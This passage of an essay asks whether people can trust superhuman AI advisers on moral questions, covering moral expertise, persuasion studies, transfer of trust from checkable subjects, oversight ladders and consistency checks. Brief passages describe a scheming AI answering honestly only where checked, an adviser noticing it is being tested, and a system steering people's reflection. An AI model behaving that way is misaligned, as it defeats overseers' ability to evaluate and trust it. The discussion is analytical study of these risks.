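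Davia and Palmira doubt that this covers every case. They think it would still be suspicious to defer if you knew that you would discuss your decision with a panel of excellent moral philosophers afterwards, and so would end up understanding the issue whether or not you deferred. They have the same reaction to a case in which a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of how you decided, so that you will end up with no understanding either way. They admit that intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable.

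### When the adviser is not an equal

The foundation's adviser is more intelligent than its staff and knows far more, yet the suspicion probably remains, which suggests that it doesn't come only from deferring to an equal. If the adviser outperformed people at every task that anyone could score, and then said that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises to old people, most of the staff would conclude that something was wrong with the adviser. They would be much more likely to believe an equally surprising claim from it about the shape of a protein.

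Davia and Palmira could say that the staff don't know whether the adviser is superior in every way that matters. Intelligence is only one of the qualities that peers share, and a very intelligent system might have acquired a moral bias in training. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. The staff would now be suspicious because they couldn't tell how reliable the adviser was, not because they thought it was their equal.

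The staff would want to understand the answer however clever the adviser is, because without reasons they couldn't explain their decision. But they can ask an AI adviser to explain as often as they like, which makes it more like the panel of philosophers than like a stranger who gives an opinion and leaves. Understanding is also only one of the things they should care about. If the foundation must choose which of two groups to help, the people in those groups have more at stake in whether it chooses correctly than in whether its staff can say why. Lack of understanding is a drawback of deference, but it gives the staff no reason to think that the adviser is wrong.

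The explanation that best withstands objections is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are. McGrath argued for this in a 2008 paper, which *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) discusses in detail. McGrath wrote that we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", to show who gets moral questions right. People can check where Tartu is by going to Estonia and looking for it, and in Goldman's example they can check an astronomer's prediction by watching for the eclipse. But someone who doubts another person's moral judgement about meat can test it only against other moral judgements.

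McGrath also noted that moral philosophers still disagree after long study, as do the people whom different cultures consider wise. By contrast, although the public argues about evolution, outsiders can see that biologists agree. McGrath thinks someone could still be a moral expert without anybody, including the expert, being in a position to know it. According to Phillips's (2020) review of her 2019 book, *Moral Knowledge*, her working hypothesis is that people can acquire moral knowledge in all the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge.

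### Recognising bad judges

People can sometimes recognise a bad moral judge even if they can't recognise a good one. Sherman describes how McGrath, in response to the philosopher Nathan King, accepted that opponents of slavery had good reason to trust their own judgement over that of its defenders, many of whom made money from the slave trade. Money distorts people's judgement about many things that we can check, so it probably distorts their moral judgement too, although no independent check shows this. We can also discount moral views that rest on fallacious arguments or on false factual beliefs, such as the racist theories that people used to defend slavery.

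The foundation could look for the same faults in its adviser. Suppose the company that built the adviser would profit if the foundation spent its money on computing. The staff could describe the decision twice, changing only which option benefits the company, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, they have found a bias without agreeing on any moral theory. If the recommendation stays the same, they have ruled out one source of error, assuming the adviser didn't realise they were testing it. They still wouldn't know whether it was right about creating happy people, since an unbiased adviser can hold a false principle.

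McGrath concludes, more radically, that in moral disputes we should regard other people's judgement as generally no worse than our own. Sherman thinks human cloning is probably not wrong in itself, but he points out that under this rule he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong, because a large majority of Americans said so in a 2014 poll. He would also have to doubt that women should be treated as men's equals if enough people around the world rejected the idea. The rule is even harder to apply to AI systems, because a developer can run a million copies of one system. The copies would all share its mistakes, so they shouldn't count as a million extra opinions.

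### Cholbi and the credentials problem

The credentials problem is the question of how a non-expert can reasonably accept a supposed moral expert's word. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, credits the name to the philosopher Scott LaBarge and argues that a moral expert must meet two conditions. She must know much more about right and wrong than most people, who already know that they should generally keep promises and avoid hurting others. Other people must also be justified in trusting what she tells them. She could have the knowledge and still fail the second condition if nobody had good reason to believe her.

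Cholbi claims that both conditions depend on which moral theory is correct. If utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert has to accept it and use it to support her advice, and the same holds for Kant's theory. This makes the credentials problem harder for the foundation. To find out whether its adviser was an expert, the staff would have to know which theory was correct, and that is a large part of what they wanted advice about.

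The philosopher Dien Ho disagrees. He thinks people can trust moral experts whose theories conflict, just as they rightly trust physicists even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible. Cholbi replies that physicists can work with either theory because they agree about what they observe. People consult a moral expert when they disagree about particular cases, and judgements about cases are the closest thing ethics has to observations. He adds that a moral theory is supposed to explain what makes an act right, whereas a scientific theory may be acceptable as long as it predicts correctly.

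His example of an expert without a theory is a particularist, who thinks that no general principles determine what is right. Suppose she has excellent moral judgement. She can tell you which considerations matter in your case, but she can't support her advice with a principle or a comparison to another case, because she thinks the same consideration may count differently there. Other experts can see that she is right, but the people who need her help have little reason to trust her. A superhuman adviser whose moral reasoning was too complex to follow would be in the same position.

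However, people trust some sources that can't explain their conclusions. Biologists, for example, trust AlphaFold because its predictions did well in blind tests. If particularists had a similar record, people wouldn't need to hear their reasons. Cholbi's argument is therefore most convincing where no such record exists. Whether an AI system could build one on other subjects is a separate question.

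Cholbi thinks laypeople can still test an expert to some extent. They should distrust someone who contradicts herself, treats similar cases differently without being able to say why, or can't answer simple objections. He accepts that supporters of rival theories can pass these tests equally well. A superhuman adviser with false moral views could pass them too, so the tests are better for rejecting bad human advisers than for identifying good AI ones.

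The philosopher Julia Driver, whom Cholbi discusses, distinguishes moral experts who make correct moral judgements from those who behave well and those who understand the nature of morality. Someone may be one kind of expert without being the others, just as a fluent speaker of a language may be neither a scholar of its grammar nor a poet. The staff could probably tell that the adviser understood the literature on population ethics, and they could see whether it behaved politely and honestly with them. Neither would show that its judgement about the happy-people principle was correct.

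### Arguments that people can follow

The staff may not need to trust the adviser if it can give them an argument they can assess themselves. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. You have no reason to think the friend knows what you like, but the friend then reminds you that you only want to ride five flat miles to work. You can now see for yourself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable, even if the friend is usually wrong.

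Moral arguments can work like this too. Suppose the staff think that harm matters less if it happens in the distant future. The adviser could give them Derek Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. Many people who consider this case decide that the date makes no difference to how bad the injury is. The staff can judge the example even if they would never have thought of it themselves. An adviser that found thousands of such examples could improve people's moral views without anyone having to defer to it.

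An argument of this kind lets people check the reasoning, but it is not an external check on the conclusion, because people still judge it by their own moral views. The argument's success is also weaker evidence if the adviser is very good at persuasion. Suppose a thoughtful friend could convince the staff of 60% of the true moral claims she tried to defend and 20% of the false ones. Convincing them of a claim would then favour its truth by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3 to 1. If a superhuman adviser could convince them of 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, the ratio would be only about 1.06 to 1, though the staff might feel equally sure in both cases.

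### AI systems against expert persuaders

Nobody knows those percentages for moral claims, but researchers have measured how persuasive AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who had 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on a UK policy issue. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

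The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The most successful in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid research time and helped choose the issues. After losing to the AI systems, 43 of them practised against the system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved participants' agreement compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it, in percentage points:

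| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

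The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more.

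Participants could follow these arguments but couldn't tell which claims were true. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

The experiments are a limited guide to moral advice because they tested policies and a charity appeal, not moral principles. In each policy conversation, the AI system argued for one fixed position, so the results don't show that it could have argued people into the opposite view equally well. The participants were paid volunteers who had little reason to investigate what they read. When the researchers contacted them again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The foundation's staff could take months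 over their decision and have someone verify every factual claim before they read the argument. Checking would remove many of the false claims, but the staff would still have to judge the moral premises themselves.

### How people respond to AI moral advice

Landes and colleagues tested moral advice directly, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 for it online. The AI model GPT-4o wrote advice to keep the promise and advice to take the extra money. In the first study, 189 people read one kind of advice or the other on six dilemmas, and the kind they read shifted their answers by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. The advice was about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, although participants rated the philosopher more trustworthy.

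The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. Participants first asked an AI system for help with ordinary problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one person, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project, to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this system about 70 points lower than the good one on a 100-point scale. But when both systems then gave the same advice about a moral dilemma, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people changed their answers.

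The study also provides evidence on advice for opposite conclusions, which the persuasion experiments did not. Among people who had used the good system, advice to keep the promise or act generously moved answers about 6 points in that direction, and advice to put themselves first moved answers about 18 points the other way. The same model wrote both kinds of advice. The staff therefore can't infer much from an AI system's moral advice changing their minds, at least on questions where people are undecided enough to move either way.

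In the third study, 663 people read advice to take the selfish option. One group saw ordinary reasons for it, another saw only the recommendation and a summary of the dilemma, and a third saw absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become conscious and feel insulted by a low price. The ordinary reasons were no more persuasive than the summary, and both made people's answers more selfish. The absurd reasons made answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to the recommendation.

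However, the summary reminded people of the main reason for breaking the promise, which is that they could get $300 instead of $200. Some participants may have thought this over and changed their minds without deferring. The researchers also didn't include a group who answered the question twice without a recommendation, so they can't tell how much people's answers would have changed anyway. The results still suggest that people who are given a good argument won't necessarily use it.

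### What ratings of moral advice measure

People may prefer an AI system's moral advice to a human expert's even if the system is not the better moral expert. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from an AI language model with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Landes and colleagues report that people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

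In these ratings, "correct" means only that an answer seemed correct to readers of the ethics column. Researchers comparing an AI system with a doctor could score both against diagnoses that later tests confirmed, but these readers have no such results to check against. They may be good judges of whether an answer is clear and considers everyone involved, but such an answer can still be wrong. If most readers share a moral mistake, they will give the highest ratings to an adviser that makes the same mistake.

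The laptop study shows how strongly such ratings can depend on what the advice recommends. Participants scored the quality of the generous advice at 79 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both to the same length. They also rated the adviser's reliability at 73 when it recommended generosity and 35 when it recommended selfishness. The generous advice may have been better, since most of us think that people should keep their promises, but anyone who says so is relying on a moral view to assess the adviser, as the participants probably did. This may do little harm when the question is about promises, where nearly everyone agrees, but if the question were whether to create more happy people, the staff would mostly find out which adviser agreed with them.

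## Whether a record in checkable subjects justifies trust in uncheckable ones

The foundation's staff can't test the happy-people principle or tell whether the adviser is a moral expert, but they can check its record in other subjects. If it has proved hard theorems, predicted the results of drug trials and won forecasting tournaments, perhaps they should also believe what it says about ethics. This would be a transfer of trust, which means treating a source's record on questions people can check as a reason to trust it on questions they can't.

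### Shulman's proposal

In Carl Shulman's proposal, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One system might strongly prefer simple theories, while another might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases. Developers would score the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the ones that did best.

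In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained how an AI system could learn such rules. People write a rule in ordinary language, a model judges which of two answers follows it better, and developers use those judgements to train the system. One of his rules is to ask whether you would reach the same verdict if the political sides were swapped. Another is to write down a hypothesis before seeing the data. He thinks experience supports the second rule. By his account, only about half of the studies in leading journals may hold up when repeated, but studies that a journal accepted before anyone knew the results hold up about as often as their statistics imply.

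He wants the rules to be few and simple, because a long enough rulebook could list the answers to the test questions. Developers would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it failed, the rules would leave little room for deception. To test the rules on hard questions, developers could give a system only what people knew in 1900 and ask it to anticipate quantum mechanics.

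Developers can't run many tests like that last one, because there has been only one history. Shulman notes that training a system on the right answers about quantum mechanics also reveals something to it about whether nuclear weapons are possible. Developers could collect millions of nearly independent forecasts about individual people's lives, but only a few about major discoveries.

### What a record can show

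The plan relies on the inductive premise that the methods of reasoning that do best on questions people can check also tend to do best on questions they can't. A record on checkable questions cannot establish this premise. Suppose the staff initially give a 20% chance to the adviser being reliable about everything, 20% to its being reliable only about checkable subjects, and 60% to its being reliable about neither kind of subject. The adviser then answers thousands of checkable questions correctly, which rules out the last possibility. The record is equally likely under the other two, so they remain as probable as each other, now at 50% each.

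The staff therefore have good reason to trust the adviser's moral advice more than they did, since the chance that the adviser is reliable about everything has risen from 20% to 50%. But another thousand correct answers would leave that chance at 50%. If they had started at 5% for "reliable about everything" and 35% for "reliable only about checkable subjects", the same record would have raised the first figure to only 12.5%. How much the record should increase their trust depends on how plausible they already thought it was that reliability carries over to ethics.

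People reasonably infer from checked cases to unchecked ones in other fields. Biologists, for example, trust AlphaFold's predictions for proteins that nobody has measured, but they can measure any of those proteins to find out how well the inference works. Nobody can test the inference this way for moral questions, because there is nowhere to look up the answers.

Carlsmith suggests a way to get evidence about how well an AI system will answer questions that are too hard for people to check. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They train the system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, it has solved harder problems than the ones it was trained on, which is some evidence that it can do so again at level 3. Peter Hase and colleagues tried something similar in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data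 for Hard Tasks* (2024). They found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, but they could measure this only because they had the answers to the hard questions.

Carlsmith warns that the method fails if a system manipulates the evidence. A scheming system could answer correctly at level 2 because people would check its answers, and then mislead them at level 3.

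The foundation also can't treat physics questions as easier versions of moral ones. To use Carlsmith's method, the staff would need easier moral questions with known answers. In his later essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith observes that people can find such substitutes for some subjects they can't test directly. For example, they can't yet grade a forecast about 2050, but they can grade the same forecaster's predictions for next year. In ethics, he says, people never get this kind of empirical feedback. They can see which moral views become popular, but not whether those views are right.

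### Why good methods might not carry over

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason may differ between subjects. For example, success in science might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. A system that had learned to prefer simple theories might choose utilitarianism, which derives every duty from one principle, over W. D. Ross's view that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not hurting others. Its success in science would not show that morality is simple.

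The blogger replies that the plan still gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter disagrees, arguing that if we know of relevant differences between science and philosophy, we can adjust for them by careful reasoning, and we can ask whether a system's rules seem plausible in their own right. This seems correct, but nobody can test the adjustments. The record would rule out some bad methods, and people would have to choose among the rest by philosophical judgement.

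The choice of test questions also depends on a view about method. Suppose developers compare two constitutions, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in mathematics | 95% | 85% |
| Score in forecasting | 70% | 80% |
| Average if mathematics counts double | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Average if forecasting counts double | 78.3% | 81.7% |

The developers have to decide whether ethics is more like mathematics or forecasting before they can choose which constitution to consult about it. That is a philosophical question, and they cannot settle it with either score.

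Even a system with perfect methods could go wrong if it started from false intuitions. Two advisers might make the same correct predictions about every drug trial but start from different moral intuitions, one that extra happy lives are valuable and the other that only the welfare of people who will exist anyway matters. Careful reasoning would make each adviser's views more consistent, but they might still disagree about whether extra happy lives are valuable. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same worry, that reflection may only make someone's beliefs coherent without correcting a wrong starting point.

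The blogger replies that training a superintelligent system might also give it better intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem, for instance, because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. This is a good reply for biases that also cause mistakes in checkable subjects. Someone who barely distinguishes a thousand deaths from a million will make bad forecasts about epidemics, so training on forecasts could correct the bias. But neither of the two intuitions about extra happy lives leads to bad forecasts, so the same training wouldn't favor either one.

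Another worry is that an AI system that has never felt pain could fail to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that systems trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that if consciousness proves necessary, people could build conscious systems to do philosophy. But systems that learn their intuitions from us may also learn our mistakes.

### Adding philosophical questions to the test

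In reply to the Forethought reader, the newsletter reports a proposal that developers also test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. A system would fail if it answered that there is nothing wrong with pointless torture, or that a valid argument can never have a false premise. These questions would bring the test closer to the subject people want advice about.

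The reader thinks the improvement dodges the question of how to decide which answers are right. This objection is weaker for simple mistakes in logic, which a proof checker's kernel can detect, than for moral questions. The moral questions with the least disputed answers are also the least informative. A utilitarian, a follower of Kant and a follower of Ross would all say that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun. If every serious theory gives the expected answer, that answer does not help us tell the theories apart (the likelihood ratio between them is 1). Harder questions would separate the theories, but the developers would then be grading the systems on agreement with their own views.

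Developers could try a moral version of Shulman's test with data from 1900. They could train a system only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. That conclusion would be impressive, since most of the system's sources would have accepted slavery. Developers would have to grade it by present-day moral views, but few people now doubt that slavery was wrong. Shulman takes encouragement from the history of arguments for keeping women out of professions. He says these arguments invariably relied on false factual claims, such as the claim that women did not want to enter the professions, and that better reasoning helped to discredit them. This history supports using AI to correct factual beliefs and bad logic more than it supports using AI to choose between moral principles.

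### Wei Dai and Timothy Williamson on philosophy as a method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, is more pessimistic than Shulman. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as trying to answer questions for which we have no established method. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he recalls thinking at about 20 that probability theory and the "universal prior" offered an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. The universal prior gives a hypothesis a higher starting probability if a shorter computer program can describe it, and observations then raise or lower that probability. He has found no comparable description of how philosophers make progress, and after about ten years on the problem he reported that he wasn't getting far.

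If nobody understands how philosophy works, developers can't easily tell whether they have taught it to an AI system. AI systems could then become superhuman at science while remaining mediocre at philosophy. Dai discussed with Forethought whether leading AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He thinks the problem is badly neglected, since almost nobody in AI safety works on it.

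One reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argues that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expects to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. Dai asks which philosophical questions anyone has ever answered that way. The commenter says that acting in the world has made their own values much clearer, which is a real benefit but doesn't show that the values are correct. The commenter also suspects that there may be no right way to do philosophy for Dai to find.

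The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much less unusual than Dai does. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he regards it as a science, though not a natural one, like mathematics and computer science. If he is right, the abilities that make an AI system good at other sciences should help it with philosophy too. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a related argument. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for solving philosophical puzzles, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks people have used to learn some philosophical truths, such as that the external world is real. The comparison is less persuasive to someone who doubts that philosophers have learned much.

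AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also argues that AI systems at or above human level would be wise. It defines wisdom roughly as the ability to predict what will happen to someone who plans and reasons by particular rules of thumb. People could partly test this kind of wisdom by watching what happens to those who follow the rules, but they would still have to decide which outcomes were good.

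Williamson and Dai disagree about how similar the methods of philosophy and science are, but the foundation also needs to know whether anyone would notice a system's mistakes. If a system had badly mistaken beliefs about chemistry, it would soon recommend a drug that didn't work, but it could be badly mistaken about population ethics and still succeed at every task its developers set. Training would therefore be less likely to correct its philosophical errors, even if philosophy uses the same methods as science.

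### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested whether training on one checkable subject improves AI systems at others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Maggie Huan and colleagues, compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, also did well in other subjects, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often became worse at general tasks.

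The result gives Shulman's plan some support, because it shows that training in one subject can improve reasoning in others. It also shows that a high score in mathematics is by itself a poor guide to reasoning in other subjects, since what carried over depended on how the model was trained. But those subjects included science questions, coding and planning, where researchers could score the answers. When questions have no known answers, researchers have to rely on someone's opinion to measure improvement, and people tend to rate moral advice highly when they already agree with it.

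An AI's abilities can also vary within a single project. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, were better at engineering than at drawing conclusions. An overconfident conclusion isn't immediately obvious in the way that code failing to run is.

Few studies have directly measured how well AI systems do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog's impression is that their answers are worse than those of PhD students and better than those of most undergraduates. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, takes a more systematic approach. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very good predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor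 is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because that choice is evidence that the box contains the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the box. The dataset from Oesterheld and colleagues includes questions whose answers both sides accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case, and questions about which theory to follow. They found that models that did better on the undisputed questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones.

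This is close to a small version of Shulman's plan, and it shows how hard the results would be to interpret. Better models may favour evidential decision theory because they reason better and see that it is correct. They may also have absorbed more of what people write online about Newcomb's problem, and could have learned the preference there if most of those writers favour one box. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train models on texts that never discuss such problems and see whether the same pattern appears. Even if it did, a defender of causal decision theory could say that the models shared a mistake.

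### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a way to produce better AI philosophers. Human philosophers would grade AI systems, and developers would improve the systems until they were somewhat better than most of the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion could still be a sign of bad reasoning.

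The ladder works only if graders at every step can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. The blogger thinks people can do this now and would be surprised if the ability suddenly disappeared. The Forethought newsletter includes a comment that this is "not at all obvious". Evidence such as *Hard2Verify* comes from mathematics, where people agree on how to mark each step. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if AI systems split the task into small parts and debated the hard points for them. The ladder is meant to avoid such large gaps by keeping each grader close in ability to the system it grades.

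Joshua Engels and colleagues studied ladders of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI systems try to oversee stronger ones in four games, and used the results to estimate how often a ladder with the best number of steps would succeed. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. With a 400-point gap between the weakest overseer and the strongest system, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. The stronger systems were trying to win, so a ladder of honest systems might do better. But the games had clear winners, which made failures easy to count.

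Small errors can also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing better philosophers for the next, and one bad choice misleads every later generation, a ladder of 20 steps has a 36% chance of avoiding a mistake. People at the bottom might not notice a mistake, because they couldn't follow the arguments at the top.

If the graders reward skill and not conclusions, one ladder might also produce a brilliant Kantian and another a brilliant utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that enough skill would reveal which of them is right, just as enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true. But fossils and experiments helped convince biologists of evolution, and climbing the ladder would not give philosophers comparable evidence.

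### Looking for contradictions

Even when people can't tell whether an AI system's answers are right, they can often tell whether the answers are consistent, and inconsistent answers show that something is wrong. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess program far better than any human could give opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI system for bail decisions would release a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

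*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka and colleagues, extended the work. It measured inconsistency partly by how much money a trader could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to a party winning an election and a 50% probability to it not winning. A trader could sell the forecaster two bets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the party wins and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to make more accurate predictions.

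This is encouraging because people can measure consistency immediately, while measuring accuracy means waiting for outcomes. But the researchers could discover the connection only by comparing forecasts with what happened, and nobody can make that comparison in ethics. Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy, since someone who gives every event and its opposite a 50% probability will always pass the election check.

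The foundation's staff could ask the adviser about the happy-people principle in hundreds of ways, changing the wording and the order of the options. Conflicting answers would reveal a mistake, but an adviser with consistent, false views would pass, as it would pass the test based on the mere addition paradox.

### When AI systems agree

The staff could also ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI philosophers on subjects where different models agree, because we should expect them to agree if they are finding the truth. Shulman makes a similar argument about politically contested facts. Scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, and he expects AI systems trained for accuracy by rival political parties to agree in the same way. Such agreement would impress an outsider who couldn't follow the evidence.

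How much agreement proves depends on why the systems agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the observation that one adviser believes it, and Y the observation that a second adviser does. The strength of the evidence from both is:

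```
P(X and Y | H)         P(X | H)         P(Y | X and H)
------------------  =  ------------  ×  ------------------
P(X and Y | not H)     P(X | not H)     P(Y | X and not H)
```

The first fraction on the right is the evidence from X alone. The second is what Y adds. If the second adviser always copies the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so it equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if the second adviser follows the first 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, because 0.8 / 0.8 is also 1. Y is evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

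Suppose five models all endorse the happy-people principle, and each endorsement on its own would double the odds that the principle is true. If the endorsements are independent given whether the principle is true, together they multiply the odds by 2^5, or 32. If four of the models copy the fifth, the five endorsements together only double the odds. In one intermediate case, each endorsement after the first multiplies the odds by 1.2, so together they multiply the odds by 2 × 1.2^4, or about 4. Someone who started at 50% would end at 97% in the first case, 67% in the second and 81% in the third.

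The staff would therefore need to know how independent the models are, and there is reason to think they are not very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The researchers could measure this because they knew which answers were wrong. On moral questions, the staff would see that the models agreed but couldn't tell how often they agreed on a mistake.

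Developers train most models on much of the same human writing, so human authors may play the part of the guru. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who explains how AI systems could know that pain is bad by saying that they pick up human intuitions. If five models agree about pain because they all learned their view from us, their agreement adds little to what we already thought.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second adviser might reach its view independently, like a second witness to the same crime. Or it might examine the first adviser's reasons, look for objections the first had missed, and agree only after answering them. The staff could try to arrange the first by consulting systems that learned from different texts by different methods, or the second by asking one system to find the best objections to another's argument. Agreement on a conclusion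 that most human authors reject would also be harder to explain as imitation, although the systems could still share a bias from another part of their training.

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If one model accepts the happy-people principle and another rejects it, at least one is wrong, assuming the question has an answer. Even if their developers trained them on the same texts, the staff would know that this training had not been enough to settle the matter.

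### Philosophy that people would endorse on reflection

Carlsmith suggests a different standard for AI philosophy. He wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He proposes this standard partly because some questions may have no objectively correct answer, as in his example of experiments on pigs. AI systems will also have to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, and his main example is manipulation. A superintelligent adviser will be able to predict how people react to almost anything it says, and our ordinary idea of manipulation wasn't made for such advisers.

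He divides the problem into capability and disposition. A superintelligent system will probably be able to work out what people would endorse on reflection, because it will be better than people at most things, including this kind of philosophy. The harder part is making sure that it bases its advice on what people would endorse rather than on some other way of thinking that it prefers.

Under this standard, the foundation's staff would ask whether they would accept the happy-people principle after reflecting in a way they approve of, rather than whether it is true. That is partly a question about psychology. They could have the adviser predict, in a sealed file, what each of them will think about the principle after six months of reading and discussion. They would then do the reading and discussion without the adviser's help and compare their views with the predictions.

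Carlsmith's example with three levels of difficulty fits this question much better than it fits ethics in general. The staff could train the adviser to predict what people conclude after a week of reflection, test it on what they conclude after a year, and infer how well it predicts what they would conclude after a lifetime. This would test the adviser on the kind of question they wanted it to answer, so they wouldn't have to assume that skill at physics carries over to ethics.

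The tests would still have gaps. A year of real reflection is not ideal reflection, and people disagree about what ideal reflection involves. Staff who reflect equally carefully could also end up with different views, and the foundation would then have to decide whose reflection counts. Carlsmith acknowledges that different humans may endorse different kinds of philosophy.

An adviser that talks to people while they reflect can also influence what they conclude. Carlsmith imagines a system that knows a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it presents the question. Such a system could make its own predictions come true. The staff can prevent this during a six-month test by keeping the adviser out of the discussion, but not when they need its explanations to understand the subject. They would then need a process check, such as examining the system's internal workings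 for signs of deception.

Moral realists would object to the standard itself, because people can reflect carefully and still be wrong. In a society that took slavery for granted, an adviser might correctly predict that most people would still accept it after a year's thought. Carlsmith could reply that a year is too short, or that they reflected badly because they never listened to anyone who was enslaved. But to say which kinds of reflection are good enough, he would need a view about how to do moral philosophy well, and the staff would have no external check on it.
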